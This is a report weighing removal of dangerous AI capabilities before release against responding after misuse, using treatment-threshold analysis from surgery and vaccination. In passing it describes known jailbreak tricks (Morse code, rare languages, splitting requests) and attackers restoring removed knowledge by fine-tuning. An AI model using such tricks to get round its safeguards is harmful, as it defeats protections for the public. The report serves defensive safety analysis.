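# When to remove a dangerous AI capability in advance and when to respond later

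## The choice between removing a capability and waiting

Capability removal is any method that leaves an artificial intelligence (AI) model without a particular skill or body of knowledge. Developers consider it when a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. The alternative is to leave the capability in and rely on the developer or society to respond after release, such as by blocking users, adding filters, withdrawing the model, or repairing what the capability threatens. Knowledge that helps an attacker usually helps other people too, so removing it makes the model less useful to them. The risk of waiting is that the harm comes and the response is late or weak.

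Surgeons face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to remove an organ that causes no trouble now but may cause disease later. Medicine has a developed way of analysing that decision, and much of it applies to AI models.

### How a model comes to know a subject

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections. To build one, developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text from across the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, the network works through that text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples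 and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, costs far less.

A model learns virology from the papers and textbooks in its training text, and ordinary training spreads that knowledge through the same weights it uses for every other subject. A developer therefore cannot simply delete the virology from a finished model.

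Leaving the text out of pretraining looks more promising. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless later training or the user's prompt supplies it. That seems right for single facts but is probably too strong for skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, warns in its technical report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that a model may assemble a dangerous ability from harmless pieces, for instance by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques.

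Many dangerous subjects are harder to deal with because they are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Someone developing a vaccine has to know how a virus grows and infects cells, and someone who wants to make a virus worse needs much of the same knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That skill would help either person, because experiments fail for the same reasons whoever runs them. Bengio and colleagues also describe a chemical design tool that was built to make molecules less toxic, which researchers made trivial changes to so that it made them more toxic. Similarly, in computer security, finding a flaw is the first step in both patching it and exploiting it.

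### The measures available

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, define a capability informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A developer who worries about one can change what the model knows, in three ways:

- Pretraining data filtering leaves material on a dangerous subject out of the text from which a model first learns. Developers find the documents with keyword lists and automated classifiers.
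- Unlearning changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, for example by fine-tuning it on text meant to overwrite that knowledge.
- A removable module is a group of weights that holds one subject's knowledge, so that the developer can delete it or keep it. In the method of Roland and colleagues, virology text always updates the virology module and updates the general weights only some of the time, so the knowledge collects in the module.

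Or the developer can leave the knowledge where it is and govern its use:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, by showing it examples of refusals or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.
- Classifiers that screen requests and answers run alongside the model and block what looks dangerous.
- Restricted access limits who may use a model, or some of its capabilities, to people whom the developer has vetted.

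Screening and restricted access depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model. Developers have this control over a hosted model, which runs on their servers, but not over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change.

Opinion on removal has shifted quickly. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* called complete removal of a dangerous capability ideal, but technically hard to achieve and possibly too damaging to beneficial uses. Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that developers relied more heavily on measures applied after deployment, which they could implement and assess more reliably. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful capabilities. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards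 Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published the same month, listed pretraining filtering among five current safeguard practices. Removable modules are less developed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes its experiments with them as preliminary, and the company has not used the method in any production model.

### Lacking a capability and refusing to use it

A model may give no useful help with a dangerous pathogen either because it has the knowledge but refuses to share it, or because it lacks the knowledge. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) calls the first condition suppression and the second removal, and notes that many existing methods achieve only suppression.

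The difference matters when someone tries to get around a model's refusals, because no rewording can extract knowledge that the weights do not contain. Bengio and colleagues list ways people have gotten models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, such as writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language rare in the training data, or splitting a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

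People have long used the word "removal" loosely. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for handling incidents after a model's release, lists training on human feedback among the ways to attempt "removal of dangerous capabilities", but adds in a footnote that such training steers a model away from dangerous outputs and does not directly remove the capabilities. The list also shows that a developer can attempt removal late, in response to trouble. The choice here is between removing a capability in advance and waiting until there is a reason to act.

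Roland and colleagues test whether a capability is absent from a model or only suppressed. They fine-tune the model on a small sample of the missing subject, 512 passages or about half a million tokens (word fragments), and measure how much ability returns. Suppressed knowledge returns quickly, while absent knowledge takes more data because the model has to learn it. The distinction is partly one of degree, since a determined person with enough material can teach almost any model almost anything. This degree is called durability, meaning how much data, computing or money it takes to restore a removed capability.

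Unlearning is hard to classify. It aims to remove knowledge, but Siddiqui and colleagues point to evidence that it can leave traces from which the knowledge re-emerges. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that the limits of unlearning are more severe when the target is a capability than when it is a set of data. A likely reason is that a capability draws on neighbouring subjects. The biology left in a model may be enough to reconstruct a deleted laboratory skill, whereas nothing else in the model implies a person's deleted records. The rest of this report counts unlearning as capability removal and treats its durability as something to measure.

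Even if a model truly lacks the dangerous knowledge, a user can paste a document into the prompt and ask for help with it, as the Frontier Model Forum observes. Filtering is also less flexible than refusal. A developer can lift a refusal for a vetted vaccine laboratory, but a filtered model has no extra knowledge to unlock. Serving both vetted and ordinary users by filtering means training two models, which Anthropic calls prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. Removable modules are meant to avoid this, since four modules that can each be switched on or off give sixteen versions from one training run.

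### The same choice in surgery

The US National Cancer Institute defines prophylactic surgery as removing a gland or other organ that shows no sign of cancer, so that cancer cannot develop in it. This report uses the term in its wider sense, which covers removing any healthy or symptomless organ to prevent a disease it might cause. Expectant management is the opposite policy, in which doctors monitor a known risk and treat it only if it causes trouble.

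Gallstones that cause no symptoms are a clear example of this choice. Stones often form in the gallbladder, a small pouch that stores bile, and most people who have them find out by accident, from a scan for something else. A surgeon can remove the gallbladder now, or leave it and operate if symptoms begin. *Asymptomatic Cholelithiasis* (Alves, Klock and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the evidence on these two options, surgery and "clinical follow-up".

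Gallstones are a useful case because researchers have followed people who kept them. *Asymptomatic gallstones* (Alzoubi, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight cohort studies and found that about 10% of people with silent stones developed symptoms within 5 years, 19% within 10 and 26% within 15. The 15-year figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 12% to 40%. If that figure is right, operating on 100 such people would spare about 26 of them symptoms over 15 years, while the other 74 would have had none in that time even without surgery. Among those whose stones caused trouble, roughly 60% had pain, 19% had acute inflammation of the gallbladder and 3% had gallbladder cancer.

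Guidelines accordingly advise against routine surgery for gallstones that cause no symptoms. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a 2025 review of gallbladder operations, adds that this advice rests mainly on studies of what happens to untreated patients, not on randomised trials comparing surgery with waiting. Trindade, Difante and colleagues (2024), in *Expectant Management or Cholecystectomy in Asymptomatic Cholelithiasis*, agree that most of the evidence favours waiting but object to treating it as an unquestionable truth. *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for cholelithiasis 2021* makes an exception, a weak recommendation that doctors consider removing the gallbladder in patients at high risk of gallbladder cancer. The operation is the same for these patients, but the harm it prevents is more likely and more severe.

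Waiting can be risky too. British guidance ended the preventive removal of wisdom teeth in 2000. *An observational analysis of risk factors associated with symptomatic third molar teeth* describes growing evidence against that guidance, because teeth left in place can lead to infection, decay and cysts. However, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to favour either removing or keeping impacted teeth that cause no symptoms.

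### The quantities that decide it

The gallstone decision turns on a handful of quantities, and each has a counterpart in a model.

| Quantity | Silent gallstones | A dangerous capability in a model |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the probability of the harm | About one in four within 15 years | The chance that someone uses the capability to do serious damage |
| *L*, the size of the harm | Usually pain, sometimes acute inflammation, rarely cancer | Anything from a single break-in to an epidemic |
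| *r*, the share of the harm that a later response averts | High, because a surgeon can still operate when symptoms start | High if the developer can block misuse in time, low if the weights are public or the damage is fast |
| *k*, the cost of that response | An operation, perhaps on an inflamed gallbladder | Monitoring, emergency repairs, interrupted service for honest users |
| *e*, the share of the risk that removal eliminates | Most of it, since the stones form in the organ removed | Depends on the method and on the attacker's resources |
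| *C*, the collateral loss | Surgical complications and the loss of a working organ | Useful functions that disappear or weaken along with the capability |

Together these give a treatment threshold, the probability of harm above which acting in advance has the better expected outcome. For most patients, the risk from silent gallstones falls below this threshold, largely because *r* is high, meaning that a person who waits can usually still have the operation. If the first symptom were always fatal, a 26% risk would be a much stronger reason to operate in advance.

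The choice also depends on which steps can be reversed. A surgeon cannot put a gallbladder back, so waiting has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. With AI models, the irreversible step is often the release. A developer who filters virology out of the training data can train another model later, at great expense, but cannot recall copies of a model trained on virology once its weights are published.

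In AI policy, Bengio and colleagues call part of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Doctors who manage silent gallstones face a similar difficulty, but the two literatures are seldom discussed together. AI safeguard researchers mostly study how well a given measure withstands attack, while surgical researchers study whether to intervene at all, given what can still be done afterwards. Two brief searches found no published comparison between prophylactic surgery and capability removal, though one may exist.

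### Where models differ from patients

A patient who gives up their gallbladder is also the one who avoids the attack of pain, so they can accept or refuse that trade according to what they care about. When a developer removes a capability from a model, the loss and the benefit fall on different people. A virologist gets worse help so that strangers are safer, and the developer who decides may share little of either the loss or the gain. Adding up gains and losses across all these people is still worth doing, but a favourable total does not show that the virologist ought to bear the loss. It also matters who does the adding. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment, and losing a paying customer affects a company more directly than a small change in the chance of an epidemic.

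Gallstones cause symptoms at a rate that does not depend on hospital policy, which is why Alzoubi and colleagues could still use a cohort study published in 1982. People who want to misuse a model, however, react to what its developer does. Bengio and colleagues describe a game of "cat and mouse" in which developers fix known weaknesses and adversaries look for new ones. One project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. An attacker who finds the capability missing from one model can also try another, or download an open-weight model and use it where no one can see. Both *r* and *e* therefore depend on how attackers respond, and an estimate of either based on a fixed set of attacks is likely to be too high.

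## How likely the harm must be before removal pays

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *Therapeutic Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1975) showed how to calculate the probability of disease above which treatment is the better choice. The method deals with a disease the patient either has now or doesn't, but it needs only a small extension to cover future harm, such as the misuse of an AI model.

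### The 1975 threshold

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, illustrates the method with a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Anticoagulant drugs lower the risk that such a clot will kill the patient, but they can also cause fatal bleeding. Habbema's estimates of the short-term risk of death cover all four possible outcomes:

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a clot | 2% | 10% |
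| Patient has no clot | 1% | 0% |

Treatment lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points for a patient who has a clot. This is the net benefit, *B*. For a patient without a clot it raises the risk by 1 point, which is the net harm, *H*. If the probability of a clot is *p*, treating brings an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*. The gain equals the loss at the threshold:

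threshold = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

In Habbema's example the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. It depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so rough figures are often good enough. A doctor who knows only that the benefit is between 5 and 15 times the harm can place the threshold between 1/16 and 1/6. The choice is then clear for any patient whose probability falls outside that range.

Death is a convenient measure, but the formula works with any scale that puts benefit and harm in the same units. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi's *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (1999) lists other assumptions: the patient has at most one disease, an effective treatment exists, and the benefit and harm are both finite. The formula also assumes the doctor has finished testing, though Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added thresholds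 for ordering another test.

### Harm that has not happened yet

A preventive drug is given to people who don't yet have the disease, and it only lowers their chance of getting it. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001), in *When should an effective treatment be used?*, derived a minimum event rate, the lowest untreated risk that justifies such a drug. It equals the rate of side effects, weighted by how bad they are compared with the disease, divided by the share of the risk that the drug eliminates.

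*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) applies a formula of this form to the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. It uses a trial in patients who had already had a clot and 6 to 12 months of treatment. Another clot formed in 7.1% of those who then took a placebo and 1.3% of those who took rivaroxaban, so the drug eliminated about 81% of the risk. The paper puts the drug's added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. If a patient minds a major bleed as much as another clot, the threshold is 4.8% divided by 0.812, or 5.9%. The average patient in the trial, with a 7.1% risk, was slightly above it.

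Capability removal has the same structure, except that a later response can avert a share *r* of the harm at a cost *k*. When a harm of size *L* comes, the total loss is therefore (1 − *r*)*L* + *k*. If its probability is *p*, the expected loss from leaving the capability in is

*p*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*]

Removal eliminates a share *e* of the risk but costs *C* whether or not anyone would have misused the model, so the expected loss from removing is

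*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)[(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*]

Removal is the better choice when the second quantity is smaller, which happens when

*p* > *C* / (*e*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*])

This is the 1975 rule with different labels. If no harm was coming, removal loses *C* for nothing, so *H* = *C*. If harm was coming, removal saves *e*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*] but still loses *C*, so *B* = *e*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*] − *C*. *C* cancels in *H* + *B*, so *H*/(*H* + *B*) becomes the expression above. If *B* is negative, removal is not worthwhile even when the harm is certain. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) adds a factor similar to *e*, extending the 1975 threshold to medical treatments that sometimes fail.

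The rule works only if *p* and *C* cover the same period. If *p* is the chance of harm over the two years a model is in service, *C* must be the loss of useful functions over those two years. The formula also assumes that the developer incurs *k* only if the harm occurs. But some costs of relying on a later response, such as staff who watch for misuse, are ongoing. If removal would let the developer stop paying these costs, they should be subtracted from *C*, which lowers the threshold. If the developer would still need the same staff for other risks, the cost of that staff doesn't affect the threshold.

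### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. The size of the harm, *L*, is 1,000 and the collateral loss, *C*, is 5, in the same units.

| Case | *r* | *k* | *e* | Loss if the harm comes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 110 | 5.7% |
| No later response, durable removal | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.63% |
| No later response, removal easily undone | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2.5% |

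If the harm has a probability of 1%, leaving the capability in the hosted model has an expected loss of 1.1 and removing it has an expected loss of 5.2, so the developer should wait. Without a later response, the expected loss from leaving it in is 10. Durable removal lowers that loss to 7 and is worth doing, but removal that attackers can easily undo raises it to 13, because the developer gives up the useful functions and most of the risk remains.

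An open-weight release resembles the last two rows. The developer loses most of its ability to respond later, which lowers the threshold about ninefold in this example. But attackers can also fine-tune the weights to restore what the developer removed, and if that is easy, the threshold rises back up fourfold. Open release therefore increases the need for removal while making it less effective. In this example, the developer would reduce the risk far more by keeping the model on its own servers, where the expected loss is 1.1, than by any removal before an open release. This comparison leaves out the value of open release to users, which may be large.

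Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, compared vaccinating people before a smallpox attack with waiting for an attack, then isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. With the later response, they expected 300 deaths from an attack on a building and 54,729 from a severe attack on an airport. Vaccinating health care workers in advance would cause about 25 deaths, because the vaccine occasionally kills. They found that advance vaccination of these workers would still save lives on balance if the probability of attack exceeded 22% for the building or 0.2% for the airport.

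Vaccination causes 25 deaths in both cases, so the hundredfold gap between the thresholds comes from the number of deaths it would prevent if an attack happened. Dividing 25 by each threshold gives roughly 114 for the building and 12,500 for the airport. The probability of misuse that justifies removing an AI capability should therefore differ for each kind of misuse.

### Which probability belongs in the rule

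The threshold model requires the size of the harm, *L*, to be independent of its probability, *p*. Djulbegovic and colleagues object that doctors often break this condition without noticing, when they define a disease by the same events that treatment is supposed to prevent.

Their rivaroxaban example shows how large the error can be. If a doctor treats "clot" as the diagnosis and the 7.1% risk of another clot as its consequence, the threshold is 4.8% divided by the product of 0.812 and 7.1%, or 83%. A doctor who compared a patient's risk of another clot with 83% would almost never prescribe the drug. Djulbegovic and colleagues call this double counting, because the second clot enters the calculation both as the disease and as its outcome. They recommend treating the patient's tendency to form clots as the disease, setting its probability to 1, and putting the threshold on the risk of another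 clot. This gives the 5.9% threshold above.

The 83% is the correct threshold for how sure a doctor must be that a patient has the tendency. Everyone in the trial had it. The mistake is to compare that threshold with a different probability.

People can easily make the same mistake with an AI model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable attacker tries to use it to start an epidemic, and a 5% chance that such an attempt succeeds. If *L* is the size of an epidemic, *p* is the product of the two, 0.5%. If *L* is the average damage per attempt, it already includes the 5%, so *p* is 10%. Either works, but multiplying the average damage per attempt by 0.5% counts the 5% twice and understates the risk twentyfold. Records of past incidents can lead to a similar error, because harm that got past a developer's existing safeguards already reflects part of *r*, and multiplying it by (1 − *r*)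 counts that part twice.

The quantities sometimes depend on each other. Minor misuse may be common and easy to stop, while the worst misuse is rare and too fast for any response, so a single *p*, *L* and *r* cannot describe both. The solution is to calculate *pe*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*] separately for each kind of harm, add the results, and remove the capability if the total exceeds *C*. This works because expected losses can be added even when the events behind them are related.

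People can also let the stakes influence their estimate of the probability. In *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Levy and Hershey (2008) studied the tendency to distort probabilities to justify a medical decision. A company that wants to release a model faces the same temptation, so it seems wise to have people estimate *p* before they know the threshold it must stay under.

### Regret, and how physicians actually decide

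Expected value includes only what happens, but people also care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Several researchers have built this regret into the threshold. In the simplest version, *B* becomes the regret of failing to help someone who needed treatment, and *H* becomes the regret of harming someone who did not need it.

Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, show that regret changes the threshold only if people feel it in a particular way. They add to the value of each outcome a term *w* × *g*(*x*), where *x* is how much better or worse the outcome is than the one the other choice would have brought, *g* turns that difference into regret or its opposite, rejoicing, and *w* is how much the person cares. Writing *G*(*x*) for *g*(*x*) − *g*(−*x*), the threshold becomes

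threshold = [*H* + *wG*(*H*)] / [*H* + *wG*(*H*) + *B* + *wG*(*B*)]

If regret grows in proportion to the difference, the new terms cancel and the threshold stays at *H*/(*H* + *B*). If regret grows more than proportionally, which Fujii and Osaki consider the realistic case, the threshold falls whenever *B* is larger than *H*. In their numerical example, *B* is 0.45 and *H* is 0.2, so the ordinary threshold is 31%. With *g*(*x*) = *x*³ and *w* = 3, it drops to about 20%, so someone with a 25% chance of serious illness would choose treatment instead of declining it.

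Including this kind of regret would favour removal, since the benefit of preventing a disaster is usually much larger than the collateral loss. But the case for including it is weaker than in medicine, because a patient's regret is part of how that patient's life goes, while a developer's regret over an epidemic is negligible compared with the epidemic. If a developer expects to strongly regret following the calculation, checking whether *L* is too low is probably more useful than adding a term for regret.

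*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested whether physicians follow any of these thresholds. The 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, considered six written cases. Three concerned a possible clot in the lung, whose probability was always 50%. The researchers varied the harm of treatment so that the expected-value threshold was 9%, 25% or 50%. All 41 would treat at the lowest threshold, 40 at the middle one and 16 at the highest. The three leukaemia cases showed the same pattern, with 36, 27 and 8 choosing treatment as the threshold rose. So the participants responded to benefit and harm in the direction the model predicts.

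They compared three versions of the threshold and found that expected value fitted the decisions worst. The best fit came from a version that combines deliberate calculation with intuition and regret, which *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* had introduced in 2012. But this ranking depends heavily on how the researchers scored ties. In the lung case with the highest threshold, the probability and the threshold were both 50%, so treating and not treating had equal expected value. The study still counted the 25 physicians who declined treatment as going against expected value. One leukaemia case had the same kind of tie at 75%, and 33 physicians declined. These two cases account for 58 of the 78 decisions counted against the expected-value model.

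### Whose losses count

Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people accept expected-utility methods more readily for decisions about populations than about individuals. Removing a capability from a widely used model is a decision about a population, which makes averages more appropriate but raises the question of whose values go into them.

In medicine, patients can decide for themselves how to weigh one harm against another. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a major bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the rivaroxaban threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some patients consider a clot 22 times as bad as a bleed, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%. Doctors can therefore use the same trial data to give these patients different advice. A developer that trains a single model must choose one weighting for everyone, including people who never use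 the model but would be exposed to an epidemic.

A developer's own interests can also lead it to weigh losses wrongly. Suppose a developer bears half of the collateral loss, through lost customers, but only 1% of the harm from misuse. In the second row of the worked example, its private threshold is 2.5 / (0.8 × 10), or 31%, against 0.63% for society as a whole. If it followed its own interests, it would leave the capability in even when the probability of harm was up to fifty times society's threshold. A company that expects lawsuits and bad headlines over misuse, and earns nothing from the vaccine research its model speeds up, may instead remove too much. Counting every loss in full, whoever bears it, would correct both errors, but this is easier to ask of a regulator than of a company.

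Vaccination programmes have long had to deal with the few people injured by a policy that is right on balance. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that in January 1976 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) proposed a law to compensate such people, arguing that society owes something to people harmed while protecting it. A member of the Surgeon General's staff returned the proposal with the handwritten note "This is not a problem." Later that year, vaccine manufacturers refused to release swine flu vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims against them.

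Compensation would not change the threshold, since it only moves losses from one person to another, but it would make acting on the result fairer. Researchers who lose a useful tool for public safety have a similar claim, which a developer could meet by giving them vetted access to a fuller model.

### Catastrophic harm and guessed probabilities

As *L* grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero. If *L* in the second row of the worked example were 10 million instead of 1,000, removal would be worthwhile at any probability above about one in 1.6 million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that precisely. If reasonable guesses range from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand, the formula supports either choice, depending on the guess.

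The precautionary view is that people should act against a harm that would be catastrophic and irreversible without waiting for a reliable estimate of its probability. American health officials reasoned this way in 1976, after a new influenza virus spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Sencer, who was then director of the CDC, and Millar report that a member of the expert committee on vaccination summed up its view as "If we believe in prevention, we have no alternative". In its memo to the health secretary, the CDC argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

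The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors reported an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people, and officials halted the programme in December. Sencer and Millar still defend the decision. They put the direct cost at $137 million, call the potential cost of a pandemic astronomical, and argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

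The best-known critique came from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the programme for a later health secretary. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their study, an epidemiologist explains the committee's logic. Of the four combinations of programme or no programme and pandemic or no pandemic, only a pandemic without a programme counted as an avoidable harm. This sets *H* to zero in the 1975 rule, so the threshold also falls to zero, and any possibility of a pandemic, however remote, justifies vaccinating everyone. The officials could not have known that no pandemic would come, so its absence does not show that they chose badly. But their argument was flawed, because it would have led to the same choice at any probability.

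Setting *H* to zero would be a mistake with AI models as well, because removal might itself contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose that taking virology out of a model raises by *q* the probability that a natural epidemic of size *L* goes unchecked, because vaccine researchers have worse tools. If there is no later response and *c* is the ordinary collateral loss, removal is worthwhile only when *ep* is greater than *q* + *c*/*L*. When *L* is very large, *c*/*L* is close to zero, so removal is worthwhile only if it prevents more catastrophes than it causes. Both *p* and *q* are guesses, but people may be able to say which is larger without knowing the size of either.

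Neustadt and Fineberg also reply to the claim that nobody could have given a probability. The officials proudly refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, which they thought would be unscientific. But when two people give different numbers, they have to explain their reasons to each other, which they can avoid if they both say only "strong possibility". In the same year Schoenbaum and McNeil were able to compare vaccination programmes using a guessed epidemic probability of 0.10. At that probability and the vaccine costs they assumed, offering the vaccine to everyone did not give the largest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine.

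If experts will not give a number, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest asking them what evidence would change their minds. They also note that the CDC had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturing was urgent, because producers were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs in which the vaccine grew. Injecting people could have waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer and Millar recall that officials did not wait because they feared the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have planned and vaccinated within two months. Much of this dispute is about *r*, the share of the harm that a later response would avert. Evidence on *r* is easier to get than evidence on the probability of a pandemic.

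A developer can separate preparation from removal in the same way. It can put virology in a removable module before it has a good estimate of *p*, and commit in advance to deleting the module if a safety test gives a specified result or a serious misuse attempt comes to light. This plan works only if the developer still controls the weights when that happens. Before an open-weight release, the developer has to decide whether to delete the module using the evidence it already has, and the precautionary argument is strongest in this case.

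## What decision analyses of prophylactic surgery found

Researchers have estimated how early surgery and waiting affect life expectancy in several conditions. They found that immediate surgery slightly shortens life on average for people with gallstones that cause no symptoms, but can add years for women who carry a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

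### Silent gallstones

Ransohoff, Gracie and colleagues (1983), in *Prophylactic cholecystectomy or expectant management for silent gallstones*, compared two hypothetical groups of people with silent gallstones, one that had immediate surgery and one that waited to see whether the stones caused trouble. They took the chance of trouble from a study of untreated patients, the chance of dying in surgery from published records, and the chance of dying from other causes from life tables. They added up the years of life each group would lose.

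Immediate surgery came out slightly worse than waiting. A 30-year-old man who chose it would lose 4 days of life on average, and a 50-year-old would lose 18. These averages represent a small chance of a very large loss. *Surgical Treatment for Asymptomatic Cholelithiasis* (Illige, Meyer and Kovach, 2014) reports that the analysis predicted 540 deaths per 100,000 men aged 50 with immediate surgery and 383 with waiting. If deaths are the unit in the threshold formula, *C* is 540 and the expected loss from waiting is 383, so surgery causes more deaths than it prevents even if it eliminates the whole risk. Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, made immediate surgery look even worse, because surgical deaths happen at once while gallstone deaths are spread over decades.

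The weakest input is the study of untreated patients. In *What are the indications for cholecystectomy?*, Potts (1990) describes it as a follow-up of 123 people, of whom 10% had pain within 5 years, 15% within 10 and 18% within 15. Potts objects that 110 were men, though most gallstone patients are women, and that more than half effectively left the study through elective surgery or death. Alzoubi and colleagues give a higher pooled estimate of 26% within 15 years. However, Ransohoff and colleagues varied their inputs widely and found the difference between the two policies stayed small.

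Surgery has also changed since 1983. Illige and colleagues put the death rate of modern keyhole operations at 0.14% to 0.5%, depending on the patient's age and fitness. Operating is now safer both early and later, so the change doesn't clearly favour either policy.

### Why a warning matters so much

Waiting does well because gallstones usually cause pain before they cause dangerous complications. This temporary pain, called biliary colic, occurs when a stone briefly blocks the gallbladder's outlet. Three people in the study of 123 developed complications, and all three had colic first. Illige and colleagues cite a larger, 25-year study of 298 people with few or no symptoms. About 4% had complications, which were rare unless colic had come first. The pain usually comes in time for a planned operation, which is why *r* is so high for silent gallstones.

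Patients lose much of this advantage if they ignore the warning. Potts cites death rates of about 1% for emergency surgery in people under 60 and 18% to 20% in people over 70, roughly twenty times the rates for planned surgery. In one group of older patients, 70% had urgent or emergency operations, and 89% of the group had gallstones that doctors already knew about.

The case for surgery is stronger once a patient has had gallstone pain. In *The Natural History of Cholelithiasis*, 69% of untreated patients who had had pain in the previous year had it again within two years, compared with 31% of those who had not had pain that year. The World Gastroenterology Organisation cites an Italian study in which complications occurred each year in 0.3% to 1.2% of people whose stones initially caused no symptoms, and in 0.7% to 2% of people whose stones initially did. The next event after an attack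 of pain may also be a complication, so a patient who keeps waiting can no longer count on further warning.

Potts compared the risk of death from planned gallstone surgery with the risk from waiting until a complication forces an operation. For patients over 70 with symptoms, the risk was 2.0% with planned surgery and 2.7% with waiting, or 4.8% with waiting if the gallbladder had stopped working. For patients under 50 with a working gallbladder, waiting was marginally safer, at 0.06% against 0.075%, but Potts points out that these patients will get older. Over his lifetime, a 30-year-old man with symptoms who waits for a complication has about a 2% chance of dying of gallstone disease, against 0.1% if he has surgery now. Most of the deaths from waiting come after age 65, so immediate surgery adds only about 52 days to his life expectancy.

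*Silent gallstones* (2004) reports that most decision analyses recommend waiting when gallstones cause no symptoms, but *Prophylactic cholecystectomy in transplant patients* favoured early surgery after a heart transplant.

### BRCA mutations

*Decision analysis* (Schrag et al., 1997) calculated that a 30-year-old BRCA carrier gains 2.9 to 5.3 years of life from mastectomy, the removal of both breasts, and 0.3 to 1.7 years from removal of the ovaries, depending on her risk of cancer. The gains shrink with age and are minimal at 60. The calculation used data on how often carriers develop cancer, how long women with cancer live, and how well each operation prevents cancer.

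Other estimates differ. *Hormone replacement therapy and life expectancy* puts the gain from removing the ovaries at 3.3 to 4.7 years. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Removal Of Breasts And Ovaries Before Cancer Develops May Add Eight Years* (1997) reports a gain of about 8.5 years from both operations for BRCA1 carriers with a family history of these cancers, "but at a great cost to quality of life". The size of the benefit is uncertain, but these estimates are all far larger than anything at stake with silent gallstones.

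Part of the reason is that the harm is much more likely. *Was Angelina Jolie Right?* (Nohdurft, Long and Spinler, 2017) puts a carrier's lifetime risk at 45% to 65% for breast cancer and 15% to 39% for ovarian cancer. The operations also work well. Mastectomy lowers the risk of breast cancer by 95%, and removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes lowers the risk of ovarian cancer by 80%, according to INFORMS's *New study provides BRCA mutation carriers guidance* (2017).

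| | Silent gallstones | Breasts of a BRCA carrier | Ovaries of a BRCA carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of trouble | 18% within 15 years | 45% to 65% over a lifetime | 15% to 39% over a lifetime |
| Usual first sign | Pain that passes | Cancer, often at an early stage | Cancer, usually at a late stage |
| Share of the risk that surgery eliminates | Nearly all | 95% | 80% |
| Main loss from surgery | A small risk of death | The breasts, and a long recovery | Fertility, and early menopause |
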